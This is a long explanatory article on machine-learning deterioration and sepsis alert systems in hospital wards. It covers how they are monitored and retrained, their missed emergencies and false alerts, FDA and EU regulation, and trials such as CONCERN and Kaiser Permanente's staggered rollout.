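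The best link to real practice is CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert prevents the outcome. A rate of 10% best matched the hospital's experience, far lower than the 50% in the worked example. At 10%, 27 of the 100 flagged patients would deteriorate instead of 30, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance.

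Colacci and colleagues estimate that a single retraining would change CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but that losses would accumulate with repeated retraining. The total loss may be small at a hospital that retrains once every few years, but could be large at one that retrains every month. The estimate depends on reviewers' judgements about what would have happened without the alert.

As a remedy, they also tested removing from the training data any patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert may have prevented one. This may help preserve the ranking of patients, but it distorts the probabilities. In the worked example, it would delete 85 of the 100 flagged patients, leaving only the 15 who deteriorated. Most of the deleted patients would have been stable anyway, and the model needs them to learn what a false alarm looks like.

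### What monitoring can detect

Suppose a model predicts that 30 of every 100 flagged patients will deteriorate, but a year after launch the hospital finds that only 15 do. The alerts may be preventing half of the events, or they may do nothing and the hospital may now be admitting healthier patients. Both explanations fit the counts, so the hospital can't tell from them whether to keep, retrain or remove the model.

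Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much treatment prompted by alerts can distort a model's measured performance. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving an effective treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

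If alerts affect only flagged patients, the share of unflagged patients who stay stable does not change, as in the last row of the worked example. If that share falls, something else has probably changed. On a busy ward, however, alerts may also affect unflagged patients, because nurses who spend more time with flagged patients have less time for the others. Staff who can see the scores may also watch low-scoring patients less closely.

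Another approach is to check the model only in patients who received no extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is valid. Most untreated patients had low predicted risks, so they are a poor sample of all patients, but the hospital can check the model among patients with the same predicted risk. If 40 patients with a predicted risk of 30% received no extra treatment, about 12 should deteriorate if the model is accurate. This check works provided that doctors' decisions depended only on the score or on other factors the hospital can adjust for.

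If doctors instead left the healthier patients untreated, perhaps only 8 of the 40 would deteriorate. The hospital could still detect a change in risk as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way. A rise from 8 to 12 would then indicate that the risk of such patients had risen by 10 percentage points, even though neither figure gives their true risk. But doctors' choices may well change as they learn to trust or ignore the alerts. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians' use of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, depended on their earlier experience with it.

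Better models are also harder to monitor in this way, because the more reliably staff treat every patient with a high score, the fewer untreated patients remain for comparison. Weighting by the probability of treatment is limited by the same shortage, and Feng and colleagues found that it reduced their ability to detect a decline.

Ansari and colleagues instead correct the observed results by estimating how many events the alerts prevented:

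corrected PPV = observed PPV + (events prevented per patient) / (share of patients flagged)

In the worked example, alerts flagged 10% of 1,000 patients and prevented 15 events, or 0.015 per patient. The corrected PPV is 15% + 0.015/0.10, or 30%, which is the original value. To estimate the number of events prevented, the hospital needs to know the treatment's effect and how much alerts increased its use. If treatment prevents 15 events per 100 patients treated, and alerts raise the share of patients treated from 5% to 15%, the alerts prevent 1.5 events per 100 patients.

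The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew how effective the treatment was. A hospital would have to estimate the treatment's effect from its own records, again assuming no unmeasured confounding. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, while a ward score may be calculated hundreds of times for each patient.

### Withholding some alerts at random

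A hospital can avoid these assumptions by withholding some alerts at random. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients a year and the software hides the alerts for a random 100 of them. If 30% of those 100 deteriorate, compared with 15% of the other 900, the hospital learns that the model's predicted risk of 30% is still about right and that the alerts work. The 95% confidence interval for the 30% would run from about 21% to 39%, which is narrow enough to reveal a large decline in the model's accuracy but not a small one.

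The hospital can also use the same patients to retrain the model, counting each one as ten flagged patients. This works like weighting by the probability of treatment, except that the hospital set the probability itself and doesn't need to guess doctors' reasons. The software has to hide a patient's alerts for the whole stay, since showing one 15 minutes later would undo the first decision. The retrained model then predicts the risk without alerts, which is not quite the risk without treatment, because staff will notice and treat some of these patients on their own.

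In this example, withholding alerts leads to 15 extra deteriorations a year. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding them becomes harder to justify once staff rely on them in routine care. It is easiest to defend before a hospital knows whether the alerts help, or when its response team can't visit everyone who is flagged. A hospital could also withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where a missed alert probably does the least harm, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

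Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer trials that randomly assign groups of caregivers to use the model or not. These measure patients' outcomes directly, so they can detect harm even when the AUROC is misleading. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but point out that they can take several years, by which time the patients, treatments and model may all have changed. In the meantime, they suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If staff act on nearly every alert and the predicted events stop happening, the alerts may be working. But successful treatment is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy if staff ignore most alerts.

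## Missed emergencies, false alerts and regulatory oversight

Even a hospital that withheld alerts at random would learn little about the rarest emergencies, because a hundred withheld alerts might not include anyone with dangerously slow breathing. Old records have much the same gap. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tried to fill it by creating artificial cases of patients in obvious danger and checking whether models rated them as high risk.

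Their main models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. The training data were research versions of MIMIC-III (21,139 stays, 13.2% ending in death) and eICU (30,681 stays, 11.5%). An ordinary test on 15% of the MIMIC-III stays would include only about 420 deaths, and few of those patients would have had any particular extreme reading for long.

### How the test patients were made

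The researchers began with five real survivors whose readings were healthy throughout. To create a patient with fast breathing, they replaced the 48 hourly respiratory rates with values scattered around, for example, 40 and left the other readings unchanged. They repeated this for each value in the range found in the real data, and for other vital signs. They also changed vital signs in pairs, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and six at a time. They created another set of patients by varying scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening, speech and movement.

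A method called gradient ascent generated the records of patients who got worse over the 48 hours. It starts from a survivor's record and calculates which small changes to the readings would most increase the model's training penalty. For a survivor with a predicted risk of *p*, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which rises from 0.05 at a risk of 5% to 0.25 at 22%. Each step therefore changes the readings in a way that raises the predicted risk. After many steps, a healthy record has become one with, for example, a steadily falling blood pressure.

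Gradient ascent produced only 12 of the 177,507 test patients. Two doctors reviewed those 12 and six others. The researchers labelled the rest using published ranges, counting a patient whose readings stayed in a critical range as a death.

### Which emergencies the models missed

The most detailed results cover three models trained on MIMIC-III: logistic regression on summary features, a recurrent network called an LSTM, and a larger "channel-wise" LSTM that processes each variable separately before combining them. The table shows the share of test patients each model correctly rated as high risk.

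| Test patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign abnormal throughout | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several signs abnormal throughout | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the models failed to recognise 66% of "the injuries", the figure most often repeated. The detailed results are slightly better, with the three models missing an average of 63.5% of the patients with steadily abnormal signs and 56% of those who got worse.

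The two networks had different blind spots. An alert required a predicted risk of at least 22%.

| Abnormal sign | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing | Missed | Missed |
| Fast breathing | Risk rose clearly | Risk rose to about 5% |
| Low temperature | Risk rose clearly | Risk rose to 8% at most |
| High temperature | Missed | Missed |
| Low oxygen saturation | Missed | Missed |
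| High or low glucose | Missed | Missed |
| High or low systolic pressure | Risk rose at both ends | Response too weak |

Logistic regression did respond to low oxygen and high glucose. But because its weights were fixed, it could treat either high or low values of a variable as dangerous, not both. Thirteen of its 17 variables had negative weights, so higher values lowered the predicted risk. When all six vital signs were far too high, it gave every altered record a lower risk than the healthy survivor's record it was made from.

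A transformer responded to more of the abnormal signs than the LSTM but missed slow breathing and high temperature. A random forest responded to most signs but not to very fast breathing. Boosted trees barely responded, even though they rank patients well in ordinary tests.

### Artificial patients and real ones

Some of these misses may not be mistakes. A patient with high glucose for two days and otherwise healthy readings will usually survive. If the true risk of death is 10%, a model that predicts 10% is right, yet the test counts any prediction below 22% as a failure. The test's label is more believable when six signs are critical at once. Treatment can also make a dangerous reading look safe in the records, just as it made asthma look safe in patients with pneumonia.

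Many of the test patients are also unlike anyone in the training data. Pias and colleagues measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one dataset would have to move to match another. It was 12.4 between the real training and test patients, but 33.4 between the training patients and the artificial ones with several abnormal signs. Some combinations are hard to imagine at a bedside, such as a test patient who has no eye opening and no movement but converses normally. The total of 177,507 cases is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of them are variations on five people.

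The gradient ascent cases have the opposite bias, since the LSTM was used to construct them. It detected eight of the 12, more than the other two models, but its average predicted risks were only 22% to 23%, right at its threshold.

The best evidence in the study comes from comparing a model's predictions with each other, which requires no labels. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 58% risk for a patient with a weak motor response, but 1% for an otherwise identical patient with no motor response. That order is very hard to defend, whatever the true risks are. It is just as hard to defend logistic regression rating six extreme readings as safer than six healthy ones. A hospital could run comparisons like these on any score it is considering buying, without having to decide which patients would have died.

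Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) quotes the team as saying that most of the models they evaluated "cannot recognize critical health events". However, these were research benchmarks, not products in use on wards, and the LSTM had only 7,569 adjustable weights. The 66% figure doesn't measure the miss rate of eCART or the Epic Deterioration Index, which the study didn't test.

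A ward has other protection against this kind of failure, because a nurse who counts five breaths a minute can recognize the danger without software. Pias and colleagues suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that obvious emergencies never depend on the model, although they expect such rules to be laborious to write for time series. NEWS already covers much of what these rules would do, and running it alongside a model would catch extreme readings but add its own false alerts.

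### Adding more deaths to the training data

When few patients in the training data died, the usual response is to rebalance the data. Reweighting makes each death count for more. If 13.2% of patients died, balanced weights make one death count as much as 6.6 survivors. Resampling instead adds artificial patients who died. SMOTE, a common method, creates each one by mixing two similar patients who died. If their respiratory rates were 28 and 34, the new patient's rate falls between them, so SMOTE can't produce a rate of 50 or 6 unless the data already contain rates close to those.

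Neither oversampling nor reweighting helped much. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risk for patients with very fast breathing, high temperature or high systolic pressure. A related method, AdaSyn, improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly on the other signs. Reweighting made the eICU model slightly better at detecting very low systolic pressure but made the MIMIC-III model worse at it. Pias and colleagues conclude that nobody could supply enough examples to cover every way a patient can be critically ill.

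There is little follow-up work. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025) added artificial high-risk patients to the training data of models that predict death within three years of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. One network then found 10% of the deaths, which the researchers call a modest improvement. The best-calibrated model had an accuracy of 92% but found almost none of the deaths. Because the models predict death over years, the results are of little use for judging predictions on hospital wards, but they are consistent with the finding that a few extra examples don't solve the problem.

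### What a wrong prediction does to a nurse's judgement

A missed emergency is most dangerous when a low score from the model also reassures the staff. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that measured this effect. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten patient cases each and rate their concern from 0 to 10. Every case included vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. Some also included a predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

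Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Performance can fall that far only if the measure can go below zero, so participants probably became more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. The notes explaining the predictions hardly helped, even where they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction, so showing staff the reasons for a score is a weak safeguard against a wrong one.

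The experiment shows that a wrong number can distort judgement, but the cases were simulated, and most of the participants were students with no patient to look at or talk to. It is reasonable to infer that patients on real wards come to harm this way, but the experiment did not test this.

Old records aren't enough to settle the question either. The Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 patients at Michigan, and Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of them still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who didn't. Nobody knows how many of those 680 would have been treated sooner without the model, or whether anyone was reassured by the lack of an alert.

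Interviews show how a falling score might wrongly reassure clinicians. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed prototype displays of eCART scores to seven doctors and eight nurses. One doctor said they would pay less attention to a high score if it was falling, because patients who are getting worse come first. That is sensible triage, but a score can also fall because a drug is holding up the blood pressure or because a bad reading has dropped out of the 24-hour window.

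Another doctor described a real case in which a clinician sent an emergency patient home because their oxygen saturation was 100%, not knowing that the patient was on supplemental oxygen. The hospital then added oxygen use to its display. No risk score was involved, but people fear that a score shown without context could give the same false reassurance.

### False alerts and the people who receive them

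The workload depends heavily on who gets the alerts. At Duke, where a single charge nurse carries the phone, the 8.7 to 12 pages a day come to about four to six per 12-hour shift, which seems manageable. In Michigan, clinicians who re-examined a patient every time the Epic Sepsis Model's score passed its threshold would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

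AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model sent more than 140,000 alerts at Yale in the first ten months of 2023, about 460 a day across the system, and that staff acknowledged 13% of them. It reports that nurses there, by contrast, completed a sepsis screen or a worry assessment for more than 90% of patients whose eCART score rose.

AgileMD sells eCART. The two percentages also measure different things, since the first counts alerts and the second counts patients. If a patient triggers eight alerts and a nurse acknowledges only the first, 12.5% of alerts have been acknowledged but 100% of patients have had a response. Yale also tracked whether nurses completed the eCART steps, and such tracking would raise the figure for any score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) repeats the 13% but credits it to Edelson's comparison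 of six ward scores, which didn't include the Epic Sepsis Model.

A low response rate to alerts is plausible even for carefully redesigned tools. *Alert to Action* (2023) found that staff at Ochsner Health in Louisiana acted on 16.5% of alerts from redesigned sepsis tools, compared with 8.4% to 12.1% of the hospital's alerts in general. If most alerts are false, staff should dismiss most of them, but it is unclear from these figures how many correct alerts they also dismissed.

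*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* asked 80 doctors in training about a sepsis alert and the treatment adviser linked to it. Just over half (52.5%) found both unhelpful. Among the 67 who found at least one of them unhelpful, the most common complaints were:

- alerts for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis (74.6%)
- alerts for patients whose orders were already in place (68.7%)
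- too many alerts (67.2%)
- interruptions on opening the chart (50.7%)

A better PPV wouldn't resolve the second complaint, because an alert can be correct and still useless. One clinician in Butler's study said, "But I'm already vigilant," and asked what an alert was supposed to change. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports similar reasons for dismissing Epic's alerts, and adds that some alerts reached clinicians outside the patient's main team.

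Clinicians find some warnings useful. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views, found that they valued predictions when the clinical picture was unclear or when the alert came with a specific action. Clinicians in Butler's study thought a score was most useful for deciding which patient on a long list to see first.

It is harder to show that staff respond less as false alerts accumulate. A single figure like Yale's 13% doesn't show whether staff were more responsive at the start. The best support is indirect and comes from studies of wearable monitors that track ward patients continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Several linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses, and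 some staff switched the alarms off. A monitor that sounds whenever a clip slips is noisier than a score that updates every 20 minutes, so this may be less of a problem on wards with a well-tuned score.

Simple bedside scores also produce many false alerts, so a fair evaluation compares a model with the alerts a hospital would otherwise have. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the company's sepsis model alerted for 27% fewer patients than an older rule based on signs of inflammation, and that a Colorado health system had 19% fewer alerts than with the Modified Early Warning Score. Both figures come from the seller, and fewer alerts are an improvement only if most of the eliminated alerts were false.

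The best-documented harm of false alerts is the staff attention they take up. Other harms are easy to explain but mostly inferred. A false sepsis alert can lead to blood tests, a course of antibiotics and rapid fluids, which are risky for a patient who actually has heart failure. A nurse in Butler's study recalled patients who died after staff treated them for sepsis when they had heart failure, though she didn't blame an alert. A false deterioration alert might also put a stable patient in the last intensive care bed. To measure such harm, researchers would need to compare how patients without the condition are treated with and without alerts, but most studies follow patients who have it.

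### The first wave of COVID-19

The best-documented incident is a flood of alerts in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in four health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
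| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share, but not why alerts at the average hospital rose by 43%, from 40 to 57 a day, three weeks after the first case, when there were a third fewer patients. If each alert took ten minutes to check, staff would have spent nine and a half hours a day on them during an exceptionally hard month for many of the hospitals.

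Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were right. Many probably did concern very sick people, but a sepsis alert sets off a routine designed for bacterial infection, which was often the wrong response to the virus. The incident therefore shows that the alerts burdened staff, but not whether the alerts, or their absence after the pause, harmed patients.

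### When data stop arriving

Staff notice a flood of alerts, but they can miss a broken data connection that stops a score from triggering one. For example, the simple logistic regression described earlier might be scoring a patient whose pulse is 112 and whose last lactate was 1.0. If the laboratory's link to the software fails and a new lactate of 4.8 never reaches the model, the model carries the old value forward and shows a risk of 1.1% instead of the correct 6.7%, with no sign of an error on the screen.

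This example is hypothetical, and the harm is inferred from how such software handles missing values. eCART reduces the danger by using a lactate result for at most 24 hours, although a patient in shock can deteriorate well within that time. A doctor in Butler's study liked the idea of greying out old laboratory results on the display, which would let a nurse see that a low score was based on yesterday's blood test. Hospitals can also monitor how many results and alerts arrive each hour, which makes a sudden drop to zero easy to detect.

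### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the first legal question is whether a score counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. In the official presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) apply them to a program that reads hourly pulse and oxygen measurements from the record and alerts staff to deterioration, and conclude that it meets none of them.

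| To be exempt, software must | Why the deterioration alert fails |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Repeated hourly readings form a pattern |
| Only display, analyse or print medical information | The FDA doesn't count analysis of such a pattern as this |
| Support a clinician's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or instruction | It gives a specific diagnostic output |
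| Let the clinician review the basis of the advice independently | The decision is too urgent for that |

Sepsis alarms and programs that predict hospital admission for heart failure fail the last two criteria. The time frame of a prediction can also change how the FDA treats a program. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical data, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

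The urgency test is based on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Faruq and Deoras say that this bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. They distinguish two errors, following bad advice and failing to act because the computer gave no prompt, and the nursing experiment was designed to expose both.

Ward scores that use occasional vital signs may meet the first criterion, because the guidance says that separate, intermittent readings generally don't form a pattern. They would probably still fail the fourth, because the alert is meant to get someone to the bedside quickly.

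The January version of the FDA guidance moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth and relaxed enforcement for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that most of the earlier policy remains. Little seems to have changed for deterioration alerts.

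For software to qualify for the exemption, its maker should give clinicians a plain-language account of its purpose, inputs, development data and validation results, along with anything important that is unknown about the patient. Software that counts as a device generally needs FDA authorisation before sale. Under the usual route, called 510(k), the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. eCART has this clearance, but clearance doesn't establish that a hospital's patients will do better if it uses the software.

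Mirugwe cites a review in which 96.4% of AI devices were cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway without clinical trial evidence. Of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures cover all kinds of AI devices, including many that analyse scans, so they aren't a failure rate for deterioration scores.

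### What the European Union requires

In the European Union, a deterioration score sold for clinical use generally has to meet the medical device rules, which require a clinical evaluation. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems classed as high-risk, which include much medical AI. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the Act's section on oversight, users should also be made aware of automation bias.

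These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Mirugwe calls the Act the most demanding premarket regime for AI, but notes that it doesn't yet require trials that measure patients' outcomes. A manufacturer could therefore document its data, logs and accuracy thoroughly without showing that its alerts help patients.

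Both systems concentrate on the product before it is sold, but hospitals often choose the alert threshold, who receives the alerts and how they should respond. The Michigan alerts went from tolerable to unmanageable in about three weeks, and the hospital itself stopped them. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that any health system using such a tool must be able to assess it quickly and turn it off. Without the tool, the health system would need a fallback, such as a NEWS chart that nurses still know how to use.

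## Whether alerts improve patients' outcomes

The evidence on whether alerts help patients comes from hospitals that compared patients with and without them. Randomised comparisons are the most convincing because, with enough wards or patients, the groups with and without alerts should have similar shares of very sick patients and well-run wards.

### CONCERN, a trial in 74 hospital units

CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from what nurses do. Every hour, it searches the past 24 hours of the record for signs that nurses are watching the patient more closely than the rules require. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy asks for every six. If a patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90, another nurse might withhold a scheduled drug that slows the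 heart.

The score appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Clicking the icon shows the reasons for the score and its recent trend. The system doesn't page anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to usual care. The units were in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and the trial ran for a year in each of two health systems between 2020 and 2022.

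| | Icon shown | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |

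The crude death rate was 42% lower with the icon, but the figure usually quoted is 35.6%. It comes from the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death at any given moment among patients still in hospital. Patients in the icon group stayed 6.6 days on average, compared with 7.2 in the other group, so they had less time in which to die in hospital. There were about 0.83 deaths per 1,000 days in hospital with the icon and 1.32 without it, a ratio of 0.63. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care hardly changed the result. NEJM Clinician calculates that there was one fewer death for every 250 encounters.

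The rise in intensive care transfers could mean that more patients got worse or that staff acted sooner. If a patient who would have died on the ward moves to intensive care and survives, there is one more transfer and one fewer death. At usual-care rates, the icon group would have had 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so the extra transfers could explain fewer than half of the avoided deaths even if each one saved a life. The extra transfers also take up beds, and Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

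The trial's death counts may leave out patients who moved to intensive care and died there. In each group, the deaths, arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and patients discharged without any of these add up exactly to the number of encounters. Each encounter seems to count only once, under whichever event came first, so these patients would count as transfers. If the icon led staff to transfer dying patients earlier, the death count would fall even if no more patients survived. The 58 extra transfers are too few to explain the whole difference in deaths, but a comparison of all deaths in each group would be more convincing.

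The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders, the trial would have excluded some of the patients in the icon group who were most likely to die. CONCERN is still the strongest evidence that a ward score can reduce deaths, but the true reduction may be smaller than 35.6%.

### Randomised trials that found no effect

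Two earlier trials of ward alerts found no reduction in deaths. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), software notified a nurse when a patient was at high risk. The alerts identified higher-risk patients, of whom 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But among patients with an alert, notifying the nurse made no difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care.

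In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) randomized whether patients' alerts were sent directly to the rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis or hidden. The share of patients who moved to intensive care was almost the same, at 17.8% with alerts and 18.2% without. Deaths did not differ either, though patients whose alerts reached the team had shorter stays. With only 571 patients, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. If about 10% of them died, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality would extend about 5 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a fall from 10% to 8% from chance.

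*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a more recent randomised trial that also found no benefit. The trial tested a commercial system that displayed each patient's changing risk on a screen and did not require staff to respond. The Korean researchers who describe it suggest that it may have failed because of the model's low accuracy, the COVID-19 pandemic and the way hospitals introduced the system. CONCERN was also a passive display tested during the pandemic, so neither the passive display nor the pandemic can fully explain the failure.

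Two other randomised studies were more encouraging but tested something different. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested warnings to doctors based on heart tracings rather than the whole record, in 15,965 patients. The warnings reduced deaths, the trial's primary outcome. In the MetroHealth study, Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics, which is a step towards better outcomes but doesn't prove that outcomes improved.

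### Stanford patients just above and below the threshold

When hospitals haven't randomised alerts, researchers can sometimes estimate their effect by comparing patients just below and just above the alert threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If a score triggers an alert at 60, patients whose highest score is 59 and those whose highest score is 61 are almost equally ill, but only the second group gets alerts. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second later need emergency care, the alert is the most likely reason for the difference. Researchers are looking for the same kind of step that appears in risk curves when doctors start treatment at a round number.

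Gallo and colleagues applied it to the EDI on four general medical units at Stanford. An alert notified the patient's nurses and doctors, who then followed an agreed routine together. The main analysis used the 963 of 9,938 admitted patients whose scores were close enough to the threshold. At the threshold, alerts reduced the share of patients with an escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

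The design deals well with differences between patients, and the researchers found no jump at the threshold in the other characteristics they measured. But the result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the effect could range from one escalation avoided for every five patients to one for every 125.

The escalation rate could also fall without patients being any less ill, because if the alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may no longer need to call the rapid response team. The study's main outcome did not include deaths, so the result doesn't show that the alerts prevented any.

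### Kaiser Permanente's staggered start

A hospital group can also test whether alerts improve outcomes by introducing them at different times in different hospitals. Researchers can then compare each hospital's outcomes with its own earlier outcomes and with those of hospitals that don't have alerts yet. The first comparison accounts for fixed differences between hospitals, and the second accounts for a steady national trend, which would affect both groups. Neither accounts for other improvements that a hospital made when its alerts began.

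*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this design at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. The score came from the Advance Alert Monitor, a logistic regression model run every hour. Three hospitals started first, in random order, and the other 16 followed in an order that suited the teams installing the system.

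The researchers compared 15,487 stays that reached the alert threshold while the system was active with 28,462 that reached it while the system was inactive. The two groups were about equally ill on admission. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the system active and 20.4% with it inactive. After adjustment for illness, hospital and time trends, the relative risk of death with the system active was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Among patients who never reached the threshold, it was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), so there was no sign that attention to patients with alerts had harmed the others.

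Crude mortality fell in all 19 hospitals, and the largest falls were often in hospitals that started using alerts only weeks before the study ended. Part of this may be an artefact, because the main analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. A survival analysis, which doesn't need that assumption, gave a similar ratio of 0.83.

Counting deaths for 30 days also helps show whether deaths on the wards fell only because the hospital sent dying patients home or to a hospice sooner. At Kaiser, deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days of the alert both fell by 4.6 percentage points, so a change in where patients died can't explain the result. CONCERN's count stopped at discharge, so it can't rule out this explanation.

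### Korean hospitals without rapid response teams

The Korean study introduced above used a similar design at three smaller hospitals that had no rapid response team. The software, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest on the ward within 24 hours. It warned bedside nurses and doctors when a patient's score was 90 or more. The hospitals trained staff in what the scores meant but required no particular response. Across 164,761 admissions, deaths in hospital were 15% lower after adjustment and cardiac arrests on the ward were 21% lower.

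The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the hospitals with and without the system overlapped only briefly. A national disruption of health care in 2024 also covered almost the whole period after one hospital started using the system. In a smaller analysis that matched patients by hospital and year, the fall in deaths remained, but the fall in arrests could have been due to chance.

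The unadjusted reduction in arrests was entirely in arrests from which patients recovered well. Arrests that ended in death or severe disability occurred in 8.9 of every 10,000 admissions before DeepCARS and 9.1 afterwards. Patients in the later group were sicker, so a stable rate could still be an improvement. Four of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a trial that will randomise when hospitals start using DeepCARS.

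### Comparisons between wards at Mount Sinai and in Toronto

Researchers can also compare wards with and without alerts over the same period. This removes the effect of time, but unless they assign alerts to wards at random, one group of wards may have better staff or healthier patients.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes such a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Alerts went to the patient's nurses and doctors, or to a rapid response team of intensive care doctors. On the comparison units, staff did not see the alerts but still called the rapid response team for patients who met the usual criteria. Patients whose teams got the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated. They also received more drugs to support the circulation and were less likely to die within 30 days. The pandemic ended the study early, and with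 so few units, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference.

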